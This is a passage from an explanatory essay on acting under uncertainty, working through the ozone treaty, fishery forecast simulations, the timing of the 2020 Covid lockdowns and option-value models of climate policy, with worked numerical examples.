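| 2050s | Ozone over the tropics falls almost to zero within six years |
| 2065 | 67% of the ozone of the 1970s has gone, and ultraviolet light at the ground has doubled in intensity |

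The collapse over the tropics surprised the researchers. As ozone disappeared, the tropical stratosphere became cold enough to form the kind of clouds that destroy ozone over Antarctica. Richard Stolarski, a member of the team, cautioned that the quantities might not be exactly right.

These results compare the treaty with ninety years of inaction, by the end of which emissions growing at 3% a year would be about 14 times as high. Governments would surely have noticed the damage and acted long before then, so a later treaty is a better comparison for judging whether they were right to act in 1987. On the earlier rough formula, stopping emissions ten years later would have delayed recovery by about 26 to 41 years. That is much less severe than losing two-thirds of the world's ozone, but it is still a lot of harm to accept for ten years of information.

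The ozone layer is recovering slowly. Governments have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The official 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continued, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

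The recovery is hard to judge from a single year because Antarctic weather varies so much. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the Ozone Secretariat ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest since 1979. Scientists attribute the large 2026 hole to unusually strong winds around the continent. According to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), it would have been even larger without the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals.

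### Does the case prove too much?

One objection is that people choose this example with hindsight. They can cite ozone to show that early action is worthwhile, or swine flu to show the opposite, but neither case is evidence of how often feared harms turn out to be real. Benedick argues that the negotiators were vindicated when the models proved to have underestimated the losses, but he is judging the decision by its result.

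It is fairer to judge the decision by what the negotiators knew in September 1987. They knew that CFCs last for decades, that the predictions kept changing, that about a third of the springtime ozone over Antarctica had disappeared, and that their models could not explain the loss. Even if CFCs were not the cause, the loss showed that the models were missing something large. On that evidence, the decision to begin cutting emissions looks sound, and it would look just as sound if the losses had turned out to be natural.

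Another objection is that substitutes were cheap, which is true for spray cans. The alternatives cost so much less than CFCs that Mexico's aerosol industry led the switch itself, so banning CFCs in most aerosols was an inexpensive measure that even David Friedman would take without waiting. For other uses, the costs looked higher in 1987. A team of experts assembled by the EPA estimated that replacement chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. In 1972, the chemical company DuPont had put worldwide releases at nearly a billion pounds a year. Replacing that amount would have cost roughly $1.2 billion to $3.2 billion more each year, before any spending on new equipment.

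The final cost was much lower than people had predicted, partly because of the treaty. Once companies knew that the market for CFCs would shrink, they had a reason to look for alternatives. AT&T, for example, helped to develop a citrus-based cleaner for circuit boards. Andersen and colleagues report that about 85% of the former uses were replaced without a fluorinated substitute, because companies changed their technology, contained the chemicals or did without them. This resembles the dependent learning in the Hells Canyon example, since governments found out what controls would cost by imposing them. But the objection still limits how widely the lesson applies. The threshold for acting was low because controls cost little compared with the possible harm, and where protection is far more expensive, the same doubts about a model could justify waiting.

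The hardest objection is that the models could instead have overstated the danger. Before 1985 nobody knew whether they overstated or understated it, and the Academy's two most recent revisions had lowered the predicted loss. If the true loss had been close to zero, governments would have spent billions of dollars for nothing.

Overestimates and underestimates of ozone loss do not necessarily cancel out. Suppose the best estimate is a 6% loss, but the true figure is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. If harm is proportional to the loss, the expected harm is the same as at 6%. But if harm rises with the square of the loss, it is 36 units at 6%, while the average of the two possible outcomes is (4 + 100)/2 = 52, so uncertainty raises the expected harm by 44%. If harm instead levels off as the loss grows, uncertainty lowers the expected harm. The thresholds in the Antarctic and in the simulated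 tropics suggest that ozone damage can accelerate, but in 1984 nobody knew about either.

The two mistakes also differ in how easily people can correct them. If the models had overstated the danger, governments could have relaxed the treaty within a few years and factories could have started making CFCs again, though nobody could have recovered the money spent on conversion. If the models had understated the danger, no government could have removed the extra chlorine from the stratosphere. People knew this in 1984, and the asymmetry holds whichever way the models are wrong. It favours some early cuts and a schedule for revising them, but it does not determine how large the cuts should be.

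Protective action can also have unplanned side effects. Some companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do little harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty's members agreed in a 2016 amendment to phase down HFCs too.

### The forecast trap

Following the model that forecasts best, a natural response when predictions keep changing, can lead to worse decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) shows this using simulated fisheries.

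In the first simulation, a manager decides how heavily to fish for striped bass and herring. The manager also wants to conserve cormorants, which, like the bass, eat herring. The simulated ecosystem has three competing kinds of herring, but the manager can count only the bass and the cormorants. Model A treats the herring as one species but is otherwise close to the simulated food web, and its forecasts are very accurate. Model B gets more of the food web wrong, and forecasts too many bass and too few cormorants. Yet fishing at the levels that are best according to Model B gives almost the best possible result, while following Model A achieves only 38% of the best possible result. Following Model A causes a steady decline in bass and cormorants, which the model correctly forecasts.

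A simpler simulation with one species of fish explains how this can happen. To get the largest catch over many years, a manager should keep the stock at roughly the size where it grows fastest. A model can be wrong about almost everything else and still give the right advice if it gets this size right. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the point:

| | Size of the stock without fishing | Size at which it grows fastest |
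|---|---|---|
| Truth | 16 | 10 |
| Model 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 16 | 8 |

Model 2 forecasts the unfished stock perfectly, and Model 1's forecast is far from correct. But a manager who follows Model 2 will fish the stock down to 8, where it grows more slowly, while one who follows Model 1 will keep it at 10.

In Boettiger's simulation, a fishery manager who learned from new data ended up with smaller catches and fewer fish than one who ignored it. The manager had two models and began 99% confident in the one that led to good decisions. Each year, the manager compared both models' forecasts with the measured stock and adjusted that confidence. After a single round, the manager was almost certain that the other model was right and began to overfish. Learning still produced a worse result than not learning when Boettiger gave the manager 42 models to choose from.

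This seems to contradict the Hells Canyon analysis, in which quasi-option value can never be negative because people can always ignore what they learn. That result assumes that the truth is among the possibilities they consider. In the simulation, every model the manager considered was false, so the evidence made the manager more confident in a false model. The manager could not notice the mistake because the poor catches matched the model's predictions.

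Boettiger does not estimate how often this happens in practice, and simulations cannot show it. The ozone case is only a loose parallel, because in 1984 nobody had a model with the cloud reactions to choose instead. But the existing models did fit the measurements at middle latitudes, where they predicted little loss by then and none had been found. Testing the models against those measurements would have made scientists more confident in them without showing how much chlorine the Antarctic stratosphere could hold before its ozone collapsed.

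*The Forecast Trap* suggests several remedies, such as considering a wider range of models and choosing policies that give acceptable results under most of them. A manager can also try something that none of the models recommends. For example, cutting the fishing quota for a few years would let the stock grow to a size at which Model 2's forecasts start to fail. Such experiments are reasonable when the manager can reverse them. But a comparable test of the ozone models would have required letting chlorine rise to see whether the models still held, and much of that chlorine would have stayed in the air for the rest of the century.

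## Lockdowns in March 2020: when delay multiplies the harm

By the rough formula for CFCs, each year of delay in stopping emissions sets back the ozone layer's recovery by about three or four years, but in an epidemic a week's delay can multiply the harm several times. In March 2020, governments had to decide whether to fight Covid-19 with lockdowns, ordering most people to stay at home. Nobody knew how deadly the disease was, and finding out would take weeks.

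### Ioannidis and Lipsitch

On 17 March, the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued in *A fiasco in the making* (2020) that governments were making momentous decisions without reliable data. They had tested so few people that they might be missing two-thirds of infections or more than 99% of them. The best evidence on the fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, came from the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*. About 700 people on board had caught the virus and seven of them (1%) had died, but most passengers were elderly. After adjusting for the ages of the US population and allowing for the small sample, Ioannidis put the plausible range at 0.05% to 1%.

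At the low end, Covid-19 would be less deadly than seasonal influenza, and Ioannidis thought locking down the world might then be "totally irrational". He also doubted that the measures worked. Closing schools, for example, might lead children to spend more time with vulnerable grandparents. He feared that lockdowns lasting months or years could lead to financial crisis, unrest or even war.

He wanted health officials to test random samples of the population at regular intervals to find out how many people had the virus and how fast it was spreading. He did not say what governments should do until the results came in, though he acknowledged that short lockdowns might be bearable.

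Marc Lipsitch (2020), in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*, replied the next day. Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, agreed that the data were poor. Nobody knew how many people had the virus, how much children spread it, or how likely it was to kill. But he thought two facts were enough to justify acting:

- Where the virus spread freely, it produced more severe cases than hospitals could handle. At the peak in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the epidemic began, there were enough critical cases to fill every intensive care bed in the United States, once scaled up to the US population.
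- Without control measures, infections would keep growing exponentially until nearly half the population was immune, and no country with good testing was anywhere near that point.

Lipsitch wanted strong social distancing immediately, to allow time for better data and, above all, for treatments and vaccines. Infected people took about three weeks to become critically ill, so a government that waited for its hospitals to fill would act about three weeks late. A low case count was not reassuring either. At a briefing on 11 March, published as Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Coronavirus COVID-19 press conference with Marc Lipsitch* (2020), he said that every place in the United States either had many known cases or had not looked for them. He made an exception for places with enough testing to know who was sick, according to Harvard Gazette's *Public urged to ramp up social distancing,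 increase coronavirus tests* (2020). He also compared Wuhan with Guangzhou, which took measures earlier in its epidemic and needed only a hundredth as many intensive care beds at its peak. The two cities may have differed in other ways, but the comparison does not depend on knowing the fatality rate.

In one example, Ioannidis assumed that 1% of Americans would catch Covid-19 and 0.3% of those infected would die. That would mean about 10,000 deaths, few enough to go unnoticed in an ordinary influenza season. If half the population caught the virus, as Lipsitch expected without controls, the same fatality rate would mean about 500,000 deaths. Ioannidis's full range of fatality rates would then give between about 80,000 and 1.65 million deaths. The surveys he wanted could therefore have changed the decision, so they were worth doing. His main disagreement with Lipsitch was over whether governments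 could safely wait for the results.

### What a week costs

If infections double every T days, a delay of t days multiplies them by 2^(t/T). With a doubling time of 3.5 days, a week contains two doublings, so infections grow fourfold. A modeller from Imperial College London, in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), later estimated that the doubling time in mid-March had been between 3.7 and 4.2 days. Even at the slower end of that range, delay is expensive:

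| Delay | Growth if infections double every 3.5 days | Growth if they double every 4.2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 weeks | 16 times | 10 times |
| 3 weeks | 64 times | 32 times |

Good fatality estimates took longer than a week. The Imperial group published its first estimate on 11 February, but the government's modelling committee did not include one in its consensus statement until after 1 March, at least 19 days later, because it wanted comparable figures from several independent groups. At mid-March growth rates, infections would have multiplied between 23 and 35 times in 19 days. Antibody surveys, which show how many people have already had a virus, also lag infections by about two weeks.

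Ioannidis's range for the fatality rate spans a factor of 20. Infections grow by that much in about 15 days if they double every 3.5 days. So while growth continues, a virus at the mild end of the range will be killing as many people a day as one at the deadly end, only about two weeks later. (The fatality rate in England turned out to be about 1% at the start of the first wave.)

The first section's formula for waiting assumed that the harm does not grow. Suppose now that a week of research will show for certain whether the disease is severe, which has probability p. A government can restrict people's lives now and lift the restrictions after a week if the disease is mild, or it can wait and impose them only if the disease is severe. If the disease is mild, acting now wastes c, the cost of one week of restrictions. If it is severe, waiting turns a loss of D into 4D. Waiting is better only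 if

(1 − p) × c > p × 3D.

If the disease has a 10% chance of being severe, waiting is better only if a week of restrictions costs more than a third of D. If the research takes three weeks, the wasted cost rises to 3c but the extra loss rises to 63D, so waiting is better only if each week of restrictions costs more than 2.3 times D.

This calculation assumes that restrictions work, that people would not have changed their behaviour anyway, and that the government would lift the restrictions after a week. The growth also has a limit, because an epidemic slows as people become immune. But the calculation explains why Lipsitch could agree with almost everything Ioannidis wrote about the data and still think that waiting was a mistake.

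### Choosing when models disagree

A government that decides to act must still choose how strict to be, and in 2020 governments had several models with different results. *Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis* (Berger, Berger and colleagues, 2020) sets out rules for making this choice. The following table applies them to two policies under three models, using invented numbers. Each number is the total loss, including harm from both the disease and the policy.

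| Policy | Mild model | Moderate model | Severe model | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light restrictions | 0 | 30 | 120 | 50 | 120 |
| Lockdown | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

**Averaging over models** means giving each model a probability and choosing the policy with the lowest average loss. If the three models are equally likely, light restrictions do best, with an average loss of 50 versus 60.

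**Maximising the worst case**, or maxmin, means choosing the policy whose worst result is least bad. This rule favours lockdown, whose worst-case harm is 70, compared with 120 for the alternative. It does not use the probabilities.

**The multiple-priors rule** falls between the two. The government lists every set of probabilities it considers reasonable, works out each policy's average loss under each set, and chooses the policy whose highest average is lowest. Suppose it considers two sets reasonable, one with equal probabilities and one that rules out the mild model and splits the probability between the other two. The highest average is 75 for light restrictions and 65 for lockdown, so the government chooses lockdown. If the second set instead gives the severe model 40% and the other two 30% each, the highest average is 57 for light restrictions and 61 for lockdown, so it chooses light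 restrictions.

Berger and colleagues apply the rules to school closures, again with three models. If Covid-19 spread mainly among children, as influenza does, the best closure would last 20 weeks. Under an intermediate model it would last 10 weeks, and if children hardly spread the virus, schools should not close. Averaging gives 10 weeks, the multiple-priors rule 13 and the worst-case rule 20.

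Berger and colleagues argue that averaging forces policymakers to state precise probabilities even when they may not know them. The other rules avoid this, but their results depend heavily on which models are included. Suppose someone adds a fourth model to the table, in which lockdown causes the kind of social collapse that Ioannidis feared, with a loss of 200. The worst-case rule then favours light restrictions. Both sides in March 2020 could describe a catastrophe, so the worst-case rule could not settle the argument until they agreed which catastrophes were plausible.

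If the mild and moderate models are equally likely, lockdown has the lower average loss once the severe model's probability passes 44%. Averaging at least lets two officials who disagree about the lockdown work out whether they disagree about that probability or about the losses in the table.

### Ambiguity and the timing of restrictions

Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, said on 9 March that he was very resistant to measures that might not help but would make people lose their livelihoods. Barnett, Buchak and Yannelis (2023), in *Epidemic responses under uncertainty*, quote this remark as an example of the view that uncertainty calls for a milder response. They tested that view by combining a standard epidemic model with a model of the US economy. The planner in the combined model does not know how contagious or deadly the disease is, how well quarantine works, or how much it costs.

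They compared a planner who averages over the possibilities with one who is averse to ambiguity. The second planner gives extra weight to the possibilities with the worst consequences, but only within limits that the data make reasonable. In the table above, squaring each loss before averaging would have a similar effect and make lockdown the better policy.

| | Planner who averages | Planner averse to ambiguity |
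|---|---|---|
| At the start | Relatively modest quarantine | 25% of people in quarantine at once |
| Peak | About 50%, around week 8 | 60%, by week 10 |
| End of quarantine | About week 15 | Just before week 25 |

In simulations using the true values, the ambiguity-averse planner's policy led to fewer deaths. Uncertainty about the cost of quarantine moved the policy towards milder measures, but this effect was weaker because deaths are permanent in the model, whereas quarantine reduces output only temporarily. The result depends heavily on this assumption, so it is less persuasive to someone who thinks that economic damage also shortens lives.

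*Timing Decisions under Model Uncertainty* (Auster and Kellner, 2023) studies when to stop waiting. Its decision-maker wants to act as late as possible but before an unknown deadline, and judges each plan by its worst result across several models. If the models differ only about the deadline, the decision-maker should act as soon as acting is the best choice under any one of them. A health minister in this position would impose restrictions this week if that were best under one model, even if waiting until next month were best under four others.

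The result can reverse if the models also disagree about how much good acting will do. The decision-maker then goes by the model in which acting achieves least. In that model, missing the deadline loses little, so waiting seems to do little harm, and it can go on seeming that way until it is too late to act. De Blasio's doubt about whether measures would help could have had this effect. Auster and Kellner show that decision-makers who foresee this problem will act earlier than they would otherwise like, because they don't trust themselves to act later.

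### Would a week have mattered in England?

The UK government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March 2020 and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* adds that if the government had introduced restrictions sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

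The figure comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They built a model of how the virus spread through care homes, hospitals and the wider community, and fitted it to data on deaths, hospital admissions, virus tests and antibodies. They then moved the measures in the model and ran it again:

| Start of measures | Estimated deaths in the first wave | 95% range |
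|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| Actual dates | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

In this model, the first week of delay multiplies deaths by about 1.9 and the second by about 2.7, so the simple doubling rule overstates the harm of waiting a week. The start of the lockdown still matters much more than its end. Extending the lockdown by two weeks would have prevented an estimated 8,300 deaths by December, about a third of what starting a week earlier would have prevented by July. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could also have led to a larger second wave, which would have required earlier government measures in the autumn.

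A second study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, projected how confirmed cases would have grown if lockdown measures had started earlier. It found that starting a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths and cut cases by 74%, close to the 75% that the doubling rule gives. The full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69. If that is right, acting earlier would also have reduced the lockdown's economic cost.

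The Inquiry wrote in its executive summary that modelling had "established" the 23,000 figure. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Ed Humpherson (2026) objected on behalf of the UK's statistics regulator that this overstated the certainty. He had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the calculation moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but stood by the conclusion on timing because it drew on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard.

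The regulator's second point matters more for the decision. The 23,000 figure is an estimate of what the country would have gained by taking every measure a week earlier. It is good evidence for acting sooner, but it does not separate the effect of legal orders from that of advice.

Some critics think the orders achieved little. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) questions whether full lockdowns were necessary to reverse waves of infection. In slides for the same work, Wood and colleagues point out that UK deaths and intensive care use had both peaked by 10 April, earlier than officials expected. If critical illness comes about three weeks after infection, as Lipsitch said, infections must have peaked around 20 March, before the lockdown began on 23 March. But three weeks is a rough average, and a lag a few days shorter would put the peak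 after the lockdown began. Michael Simmons, in *The Spectator*, adds that phone data show people taking precautions before the lockdown, and that Sweden's first wave of deaths followed a similar path to the UK's.

An article in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, which found that lockdowns reduced Covid-19 deaths by an average of just over 3%. The article concludes that an extra week of lockdown could not have halved England's deaths. But the 3% is the average effect of lockdowns alone, while the 23,000 is the estimated effect of introducing every measure in England earlier, including voluntary ones. Both figures could be roughly right if people's own caution accounted for most of the reduction in deaths and an extra week of it in mid-March would have saved many lives. The evidence for early action of some kind is therefore stronger than the evidence for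 early compulsion.

### What lockdowns cost, and which costs were permanent

Wood and colleagues also compare the cost of the UK's response with what the health service usually pays to save lives. Early modelling had predicted about 500,000 deaths with minimal measures. After subtracting the deaths that occurred, they take 300,000 as the most lives the response could have saved, with each person gaining about ten years. They estimate that the response cost £1 trillion in borrowing and lost output, or about £333,000 per year of life gained. The body that approves medicines for the health service usually accepts up to £30,000 per year.

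Government measures did not cause all of the trillion, since a frightened public would have spent less anyway. But the measures would meet the usual limit only if they caused no more than 9% of it. The answer also depends on the value placed on a life. The cost is about £3.3 million per life saved, several times the value Marzocchi and Woo used for Vesuvius but well below the $10 million Woo used for Mount Ontake.

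This calculation covers the whole response, so it bears on whether to have lockdowns at all and doesn't justify starting the same lockdown a week later. If an earlier start would have halved the lockdown's length, even someone who cared only about its cost should have wanted it to start earlier.

A government can lift a lockdown in a day, but it cannot reverse all of the effects or recover the money already spent. Some patients missed treatment they needed, and for some illnesses a delay of months does permanent harm. Schools can make up some of the lost teaching, but they cannot give children back a year with their friends at age six.

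Wood and colleagues are most concerned about poverty, which shortens lives. They estimate that the UK's present population already loses between 140 and 290 million years of life to deprivation. The response could have saved at most about three million, so a 1% to 2% increase in the loss from deprivation would cancel that gain. They do not show that lockdowns caused such an increase, and an uncontrolled epidemic would also have damaged the economy. But the possibility weakens the contrast in Barnett and colleagues' model between permanent deaths and temporary economic losses.

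### Do severe restrictions need stronger evidence?

The philosophers Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant object that governments owe people strong evidence before severely restricting their freedom, and that governments did not have it in spring 2020. They think a lockdown could be justified in principle.

This objection can be read as a claim about how much harm lockdowns do. If losing one's freedom is a serious harm in itself, a lockdown does more harm than economists' figures suggest, and the action threshold is higher. A supporter of lockdowns can accept that and still argue that the expected deaths were above the threshold. But if the objection is that no probability of harm justifies a lockdown until the evidence reaches a certain quality, it faces the difficulty Lipsitch described. The evidence would have arrived after infections had multiplied many times, and people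 who died in the meantime would have lost their freedom too.

Governments could instead require stronger evidence for longer restrictions. A government might impose two weeks of restrictions based on weak evidence, begin random testing on the first day, and let the restrictions expire unless the test results justified extending them. In *COVID-19, uncertainty, and moral experiments*, Klenk and Van de Poel (2021) similarly argue that policymakers facing this kind of uncertainty should try policies and learn from the experience rather than deliberate until they are sure which one is right.

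A short lockdown of this kind would have given Lipsitch the speed he wanted and Ioannidis the data. It would also have partly met the philosophers' objection, provided the government was willing to end it. This condition matters because the Inquiry found that none of the UK's four governments entered lockdown with a strategy for when or how to end it. The Inquiry recommends safeguards for future emergency powers, including time limits and regular reports on their use.

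## Cutting greenhouse gas emissions: when acting and waiting are both hard to undo

Climate policy is harder to reverse than a lockdown, whether a government acts or waits. Carbon dioxide from a power station warms the planet for centuries, and a country that closes the station early cannot recover the cost if the warming turns out to be mild. The chance to learn more was a reason to wait in Hells Canyon, but with greenhouse gases it could be a reason either to wait or to cut emissions now.

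### Two opposed irreversibilities

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) describes why both cutting emissions and waiting to cut them are hard to undo. Cutting emissions has sunk costs, because companies have to install filters on coal plants or replace working machines with more efficient ones. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores the value of keeping that money until more is known, so it is biased towards acting. But the gases and the damage they do also persist, and an analysis that ignores this is biased towards waiting.

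Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere much longer than others. *Option Values and the Timing of Climate Policy* (Bretteville and Aaheim, 2003) gives lifetimes of 12 years for methane, 114 years for nitrous oxide and up to 200 years for carbon dioxide, which has no single lifetime because several processes remove it at different speeds. The warming lasts longer than the gases do. *Optimal learning on climate change* (van Wijnbergen and Willems, 2012) cites research finding that temperatures could take 1,000 years to fall significantly even if people stopped emitting altogether.

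Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, explains why the dam was an easier case than climate change. Building a dam destroys a valley and spends money that can't be recovered, and both are reasons to wait. Protecting the valley costs little up front, but protecting the climate takes heavy investment.

### Pindyck's example

Pindyck compares the two effects in an example with invented numbers. A country emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollutant decays each year. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. The government can end the emissions permanently for $2 billion, which it cannot recover. In ten years it will learn whether each ton will do $10 or $30 of damage a year from then on, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

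With a discount rate of 4%, the benefit of ending the emissions is

(300,000 × $20) / (0.04 × 0.06) = $2.5 billion.

The 0.06 is the discount rate plus the decay rate, because discounting and decay both shrink the damage from each ton. Dividing by 0.04 converts a yearly benefit that lasts forever into a single sum. Acting now therefore has a net benefit of $0.5 billion and would be worth doing under an ordinary analysis.

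Now suppose the government waits. If the damage turns out to be $30 per ton, ending the emissions is worth $3.75 billion, or $1.75 billion after paying for it. If the damage is $10, ending them is worth $1.25 billion, less than the $2 billion cost, so the government does nothing. A dollar in ten years is worth 67 cents today, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 1.75 × 0.67, or $0.587 billion. That is $0.087 billion more than acting now is worth.

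The result is close, and changing one assumption can reverse it:

| Version of the example | Acting now ($ billion) | Waiting ten years ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.59 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| Pollutant decays half as fast (1% a year) | 1.00 | 0.84 | Act, by 0.162 |
| Later damage is $0 or $40 per ton | 0.50 | 1.01 | Wait, by 0.506 |
| Both changes | 1.00 | 1.34 | Wait, by 0.341 |
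| Government can recover 90% of the cost | 0.68 | 0.59 | Act, by 0.098 |

If the gas decays more slowly, each ton does damage for longer, so ending the emissions is worth $3 billion instead of $2.5 billion. Delay then costs more, and the government loses less if it acts and the damage turns out to be low.

This effect comes from greater total damage, although Pindyck attributes it to greater irreversibility. If the pollutant decayed half as fast but did a sixth less damage per ton each year, the benefit would still be $2.5 billion and waiting would still be better by the same $0.087 billion. Damage in this example is proportional to the amount of pollutant, so a ton emitted now does not make later tons more harmful, and the pollutant's persistence matters only because it increases total damage.

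If the spread of possible damage widens but the average is still $20, acting now is worth the same as before. But if the damage turns out to be zero, a government that has already acted has spent $2 billion for no further benefit, which it could have avoided by waiting. As long as the average stays the same, the advantage of waiting depends only on how much society would regret having acted if the news is good. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

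A government that acts now and then gets good news can end the policy and recover most of the money. Acting now is the better choice if the government can recover more than about 75% of the cost.

In the original example, acting now would be better if the government had to wait more than 14 years for the news. With the wider spread, the limit is about 27 years. News that comes after ten years must also be right at least 90% of the time for waiting to be better.

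A government can also cut some emissions now and others later, rather than all or none at once. On the original figures, ending one ton of yearly emissions is worth $8,333 on average, so an ordinary analysis would approve any cut that costs less than that. Taking the option to wait into account lowers the limit to about $6,230. Cuts that cost less than this lower limit are worth making at once, and cuts that cost between the two limits should wait for the news. Ending all the emissions costs an average of $6,667 per ton, which is above the lower limit, so waiting is better when the government must choose all or nothing. David Friedman drew the same division between cheap and expensive measures, and this calculation adds a figure for the dividing line.

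Pindyck also built a model in which the government can act at any time and the damage fluctuates unpredictably from year to year. With his central figures, the government should wait until the expected benefit is more than twice the cost. This is a much stronger case for delay, but the model again assumes a single decision to end all emissions at an unrecoverable cost.

### When the prospect of learning favours caution

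Economists have looked for general conditions under which people who expect to learn more should emit less now. The main results come from two-period models, in which a planner (an imaginary government that wants the best outcome for everyone) chooses emissions now, may learn something, and then chooses again later.

De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, sets out the idea that connects them. Let a be emissions now, V_N(a) the best expected outcome if the planner will learn nothing, and V_L(a) the best expected outcome if the planner will learn. The value of the information is the same difference that defined quasi-option value for the dam, now worked out for any level of emissions:

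I(a) = V_L(a) − V_N(a).

A planner who expects to learn should choose the a that maximises V_N(a) + I(a). If I(a) falls as emissions rise, meaning the information would be more useful after low emissions than after high ones, this planner should emit less than one who expects to learn nothing.

**Epstein (1980)** found a test, covering every kind of information, for whether the prospect of learning should raise or lower emissions now. Let J(a, p) be the best outcome a planner can expect after emitting a and assigning probabilities p to the possible states of the climate. If ∂J/∂a, the effect of emitting slightly more, is concave in p (its graph bends downwards), the prospect of learning lowers the best level of emissions now. If it is convex, the prospect of learning raises that level. If it is neither, the answer depends on what the planner will learn. The test is powerful but hard to apply,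 because its condition is difficult to relate to ordinary assumptions about costs and damage.

In *The curious role of "learning" in climate policy*, **Webster (2002)** shows that future learning affects today's choice only if today's emissions change the cost or damage of an additional ton later. Otherwise, the planner can choose today's emissions without considering what people will know tomorrow. In a larger model of the climate and the economy, Webster found that the periods were so weakly connected that the best emissions limit was the same with or without learning. He also thought that most such models left out connections that could be important.

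Kolstad (1996) studied both irreversibilities together. Bretteville and Aaheim summarise his finding that learning does not affect the decision if it is slow compared with the decay of the pollutant and the wearing out of equipment. If learning is faster, the direction of its effect depends on whether the pollutant or the equipment lasts longer, and on how much damage people expect. In Kolstad's numerical work, sunk investment mattered more than the irreversibility of emissions. But later economists pointed out that his equipment never wore out, and that adding a little depreciation reversed this conclusion. Others noticed that the irreversibility of emissions could not affect his results, because the planner would never have chosen negative emissions.

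Not everything irreversible calls for caution. A planner who learns that a gas is worse than expected can make up for past emissions by emitting less in future. Past emissions constrain the planner only if the planner would like to remove gas from the air and cannot. Bretteville and Aaheim show that persistent gases add an option value to early cuts only if there is some chance of this happening. Likewise, sunk investment adds an option value to waiting only if there is some chance that the planner will wish to undo it.

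**Ulph and Ulph (1997)** found that for most of the values they tried, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less now. This can happen even without any sunk investment, as a small example shows. Suppose a country gets a benefit of x − x²/2 from emitting x units in each of two periods, so it would emit 1 unit per period if the gas were harmless. The damage is k/2 times the square of total emissions, where k is equally likely to be zero or a positive number.

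| If the gas is harmful, k is | Best emissions now, no learning | Best emissions now, with learning | Later emissions if the gas proves harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |

In both rows the planner emits more now if news is coming, because it will stop emitting completely if the news is bad. In the second row, a planner who could remove the gas from the air would emit 0.43 now and remove 0.14 later if the gas proved harmful. Since removal is impossible, the best choice now falls to 0.33. Irreversibility therefore lowers emissions now, but being able to cut emissions after bad news raises them by more.

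The result reverses if a planner who expected no news would already intend to stop emitting in the second period. Bad news then doesn't change the plan, while good news leads the planner to emit more later. Those extra emissions make today's emissions more harmful because damage rises faster as emissions accumulate.

**Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000)** showed that the effect of learning also depends on attitudes to risk. In their model, people benefit from emissions in two periods and then suffer damage that reduces what they can consume. Learning makes it worthwhile to keep more freedom for later, but it also makes the future safer, so people have less reason to make sacrifices for it now. The first effect is larger, and learning favours lower emissions now, if people's prudence (how much more they save when the future becomes riskier) is more than twice their aversion to risk. In the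 family of utility functions the economists use, this happens when a parameter that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value is below 1. At exactly 1, learning makes no difference, and above 1 it favours higher emissions now.

These theorems rule out the claim that expecting to learn about an irreversible harm is always a reason to be more careful, and the opposite claim that it is always a reason to wait. De Lara concludes that only a restricted class of preferences makes learning always favour caution.

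### Does more uncertainty favour delay or urgency?

The economist Alex Tabarrok defended waiting in a 2007 Marginal Revolution post, *Uncertainty is the Friend of Delay*. He compares the decision to choosing one of 100 doors that are hard to leave once entered. He argues that people should wait longer the more the doors might differ, if they gradually learn what is behind each one. The cognitive psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in two papers from 2014. According to Science 2.0, they found that the expected damage from warming increases with uncertainty about the warming. In Lewandowsky's words, "greater uncertainty will make things even worse", so anyone who appeals to uncertainty should want faster emissions cuts.

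Both arguments are sound, but they rest on different comparisons, as do those of Smith and Stern and of David Friedman. Lewandowsky and colleagues compare cutting emissions with not cutting them, while Tabarrok compares cutting them now with deciding later.

In the following example, the best estimate of warming is 3 °C, and a measure that costs 8 would prevent all the damage. Damage is three times the warming in the linear case and the square of the warming in the accelerating case, so both give a damage of 9 at 3 °C. A planner who waits will learn the true warming and act only if the damage is above 8.

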